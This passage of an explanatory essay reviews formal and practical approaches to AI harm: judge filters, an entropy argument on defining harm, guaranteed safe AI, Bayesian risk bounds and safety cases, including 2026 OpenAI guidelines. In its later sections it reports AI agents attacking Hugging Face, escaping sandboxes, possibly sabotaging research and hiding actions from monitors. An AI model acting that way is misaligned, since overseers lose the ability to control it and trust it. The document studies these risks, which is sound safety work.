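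Their clearest example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a stack of layers always finishes. Putting the network inside a loop can break this guarantee. For example, a language model running as an agent may repeat until it outputs a signal that it is done, which might never happen. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee.

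If a network is certain to halt and its input has a fixed length, people could in principle check every input. But an 80-character question at seven bits per character has about 4 × 10¹⁶⁸ possible forms, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues instead suggest filtering the answers with a "judge" function that approves or rejects each question-and-answer pair. If it rejects a pair, the system prints a harmless default answer. Every answer the system prints then satisfies the judge, regardless of how bad the network is.

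This guarantee is real, but it leaves the difficult part, recognizing harm, to the judge. The hospital would need a program that can recognize a compound that will destroy the liver in five years. If the judge rejected every new molecule, the system would be no more useful to the hospital than a blank page. Harm is also defined here as a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, so the structure of a poison and the method for making it can each pass separately, as in Spera's example. Because combining harmless parts can produce something harmful, the method suits halting much better than safety.

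### Can anyone write down what harm is?

The judge, the forbidden act and the HarmHumans instruction are all placeholders for a definition that somebody else has to supply. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that no complete definition of harm is possible.

The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and *K* the information in a specification, such as a rulebook. Then H(*O*) is the number of bits it takes on average to learn the truth, and the mutual information I(*O*; *K*) is how many of those bits the rulebook supplies. Young's theorem is that

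I(*O*; *K*) < H(*O*)

whenever the truth about harm is "external" to the specification. The proof has two steps. Because *O* is external, it contains information that *K* lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, so a perfect specification is impossible.

The theorem assumes its conclusion in the first step. If "external" means that the rulebook is missing some information, the theorem only restates that assumption. If "external" has its ordinary meaning, that harm is a fact about the world and not about the rulebook, the theorem is false. Suppose ten compounds each have an independent 50% chance of being toxic, so the truth about all ten has an entropy of 10 bits. A laboratory tests them without error and copies the results into the rulebook. The rulebook now supplies all 10 bits, although the compounds' toxicity is still a fact about the world.

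Information theory guarantees only that I(*O*; *K*) is never greater than H(*O*). Young suggests testing the claim by measuring both quantities, for example on 1,000 medical triage decisions where people disagree about what is harmful. If the disagreement came to 0.8 bits and the system's predictions captured 0.4 bits, half would be missing. That would show this system was imperfect, but not that every possible system must be.

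Young's informal argument is better than the theorem. When a doctor has to choose between treating one patient with severe injuries and five with moderate ones, people disagree about which choice does less harm, and more data about the injuries won't settle the disagreement. The paper calls the spread of meanings people attach to a word its "semantic entropy". But if people mean different things by "harm", there may be no single true classification *O* that a rulebook could fail to match.

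An incomplete definition can also be good enough for safety. A rulebook that bans every compound with any sign of toxicity will ban many harmless ones, so it doesn't define harm accurately. But if every harmful compound shows some sign of toxicity, the rulebook bans them all. Mutual information can't distinguish banning a harmless compound from the hospital approving a poison. Pérez-Acle's checkable lists work because a gatekeeper can tolerate rejecting some harmless things.

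### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to get a proof about the world, and not just about a program, is a research agenda called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
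- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The hospital's world model would have to cover how a compound acts on the body and what doctors do with a recipe. The specification might be that each patient has less than a 0.1% chance of dying of liver failure within five years because of the treatment. The verifier would have to show that every answer the oracle can give stays within that limit, or at least bound the chance that one doesn't.

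Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verification here, because the verifier doesn't have to judge every conceivable system. Developers can keep redesigning their system until they find a version they can prove meets the criterion, and leave the others switched off. A powerful AI could search for the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

The certificate is only as reliable as the world model, so a model that omits the liver could yield a valid proof that the compound is safe even if it damages the liver. Nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to rule out unknown side effects, which is why hospitals run trials. The method looks far more practical for a narrower claim, such as that the program controlling the printer never sends more than ten bits, because people can describe a printer almost completely.

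Guaranteed safe AI doesn't include a definition of harm. The specification can be a limit on deaths, a limit on impact or a formula for counterfactual harm, and the proof will have the weaknesses of whichever one the hospital chooses. A verified limit of one million excess deaths a year would still permit the pesticide. The formula of Richens and colleagues fits the framework well because it needs a causal model, which the world model would supply, but somebody would still have to choose the default action.

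### A bound on the risk of each action

Since nobody knows which world model is right, an AI system could weigh many at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, BoMAI designer Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds despite this uncertainty. A guardrail would calculate this limit before each action and block the action if it was too high.

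They start with a set of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as evidence comes in. An average over the theories is not cautious enough, because the true theory might be an unlikely one that predicts disaster. They therefore look for the worst prediction among the theories that remain plausible. In simplified form, with *a* for the action and *M* for a theory,

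P(harm from *a*) ≤ the largest P(harm from *a* according to *M*) among plausible *M*

Here a theory counts as plausible as long as its probability has not dropped below a fraction *δ* of its prior. If the true theory is among those considered, the chance that it ever stops being plausible is at most *δ*. The probability that the inequality holds at every step is therefore at least 1 − *δ*.

Suppose the hospital has three theories about a new compound. It harms 0.1% of patients (prior probability 90%), 10% of patients (9%) or 90% of patients (1%). With *δ* at 1%, treating patients who all stay well has this effect:

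| Patients treated, none harmed | Average estimate of the risk to the next patient | Worst plausible theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At first, the average makes the compound look like a reasonable risk for a dying patient, while the cautious limit would block it. The two agree only after dozens of patients have been treated. The guardrail would never have allowed those treatments, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as animal tests or a trial that people approved despite the warning.

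The limit can be far too low if the true theory is not in the set. None of the three theories allows for a compound that leaves patients well for five years and then destroys their livers. If the drug were such a compound, 50 healthy patients would still bring the limit down to 0.1%, when the true probability of harm is close to 100%. Adding more theories helps, but the guardrail then has to search a vast set for the worst plausible one, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do that in practice.

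Harm here is a yes-or-no event specified in advance, and the limit applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up over many answers. A thousand blinded patients count as a thousand separate events, with no measure of how bad each one is.

### Safety cases

Airlines and nuclear plant operators rely on safety cases rather than proof that nobody will be hurt. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using them for the most capable AI models.

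The claim is much easier to support if it names the setting. The hospital could argue that only four named researchers see its oracle's answers, that a laboratory tests every compound on liver cells and animals, and that the first trial has 20 patients and a long follow-up. It wouldn't have to argue that the oracle is safe for every reader and every question.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) works through an example for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would train the agent through debate, a method in which AI systems point out the flaws in each other's answers. The case depends on four claims:

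- The agent has become good at debating.
- An agent that debates well is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The last claim connects the argument to harm. Being mostly honest may be enough for an agent that runs thousands of small experiments, because one false result among them does little damage, but it isn't enough for an oracle whose next answer goes straight to a clinic. The sketch covers only sabotage by the agent, so an honest mistake about the liver would need a separate argument. The sketch also lists problems that researchers would have to solve before the case was convincing.

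A safety case has to assume a definition of acceptable harm and, unlike a theorem, leaves that definition to judgement. This helps when experts disagree about a formula, but it also lets a company choose a standard it already meets. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering and law, want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases.

OpenAI has called for companies to write safety cases earlier, before a frontier model goes through reinforcement learning. It published guidelines proposing this on September 29, 2026, while it had paused training of its most capable models. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the case in their performance reviews. If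 nobody responded to a serious safety alert in time, training would pause automatically.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

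In these guidelines, harm mainly means a model acting outside its permitted limits, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An escape counts against the model even if it injures nobody. If an oracle stays in its box but prints a lethal recipe at a user's request, that falls under the rules on deployment.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of its restricted environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. The reviewers had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,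 but they had not verified this. Outsiders who can't check the evidence have to take much of a safety case like this on trust.

By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Extra layers reduce the risk most when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each miss one escape in ten will together miss one in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same escapes.

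In December, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, for the earliest such level, they would focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Inspectors can test monitoring more easily than they can test for harm, by planting bad behaviour and counting how often the monitors catch it.
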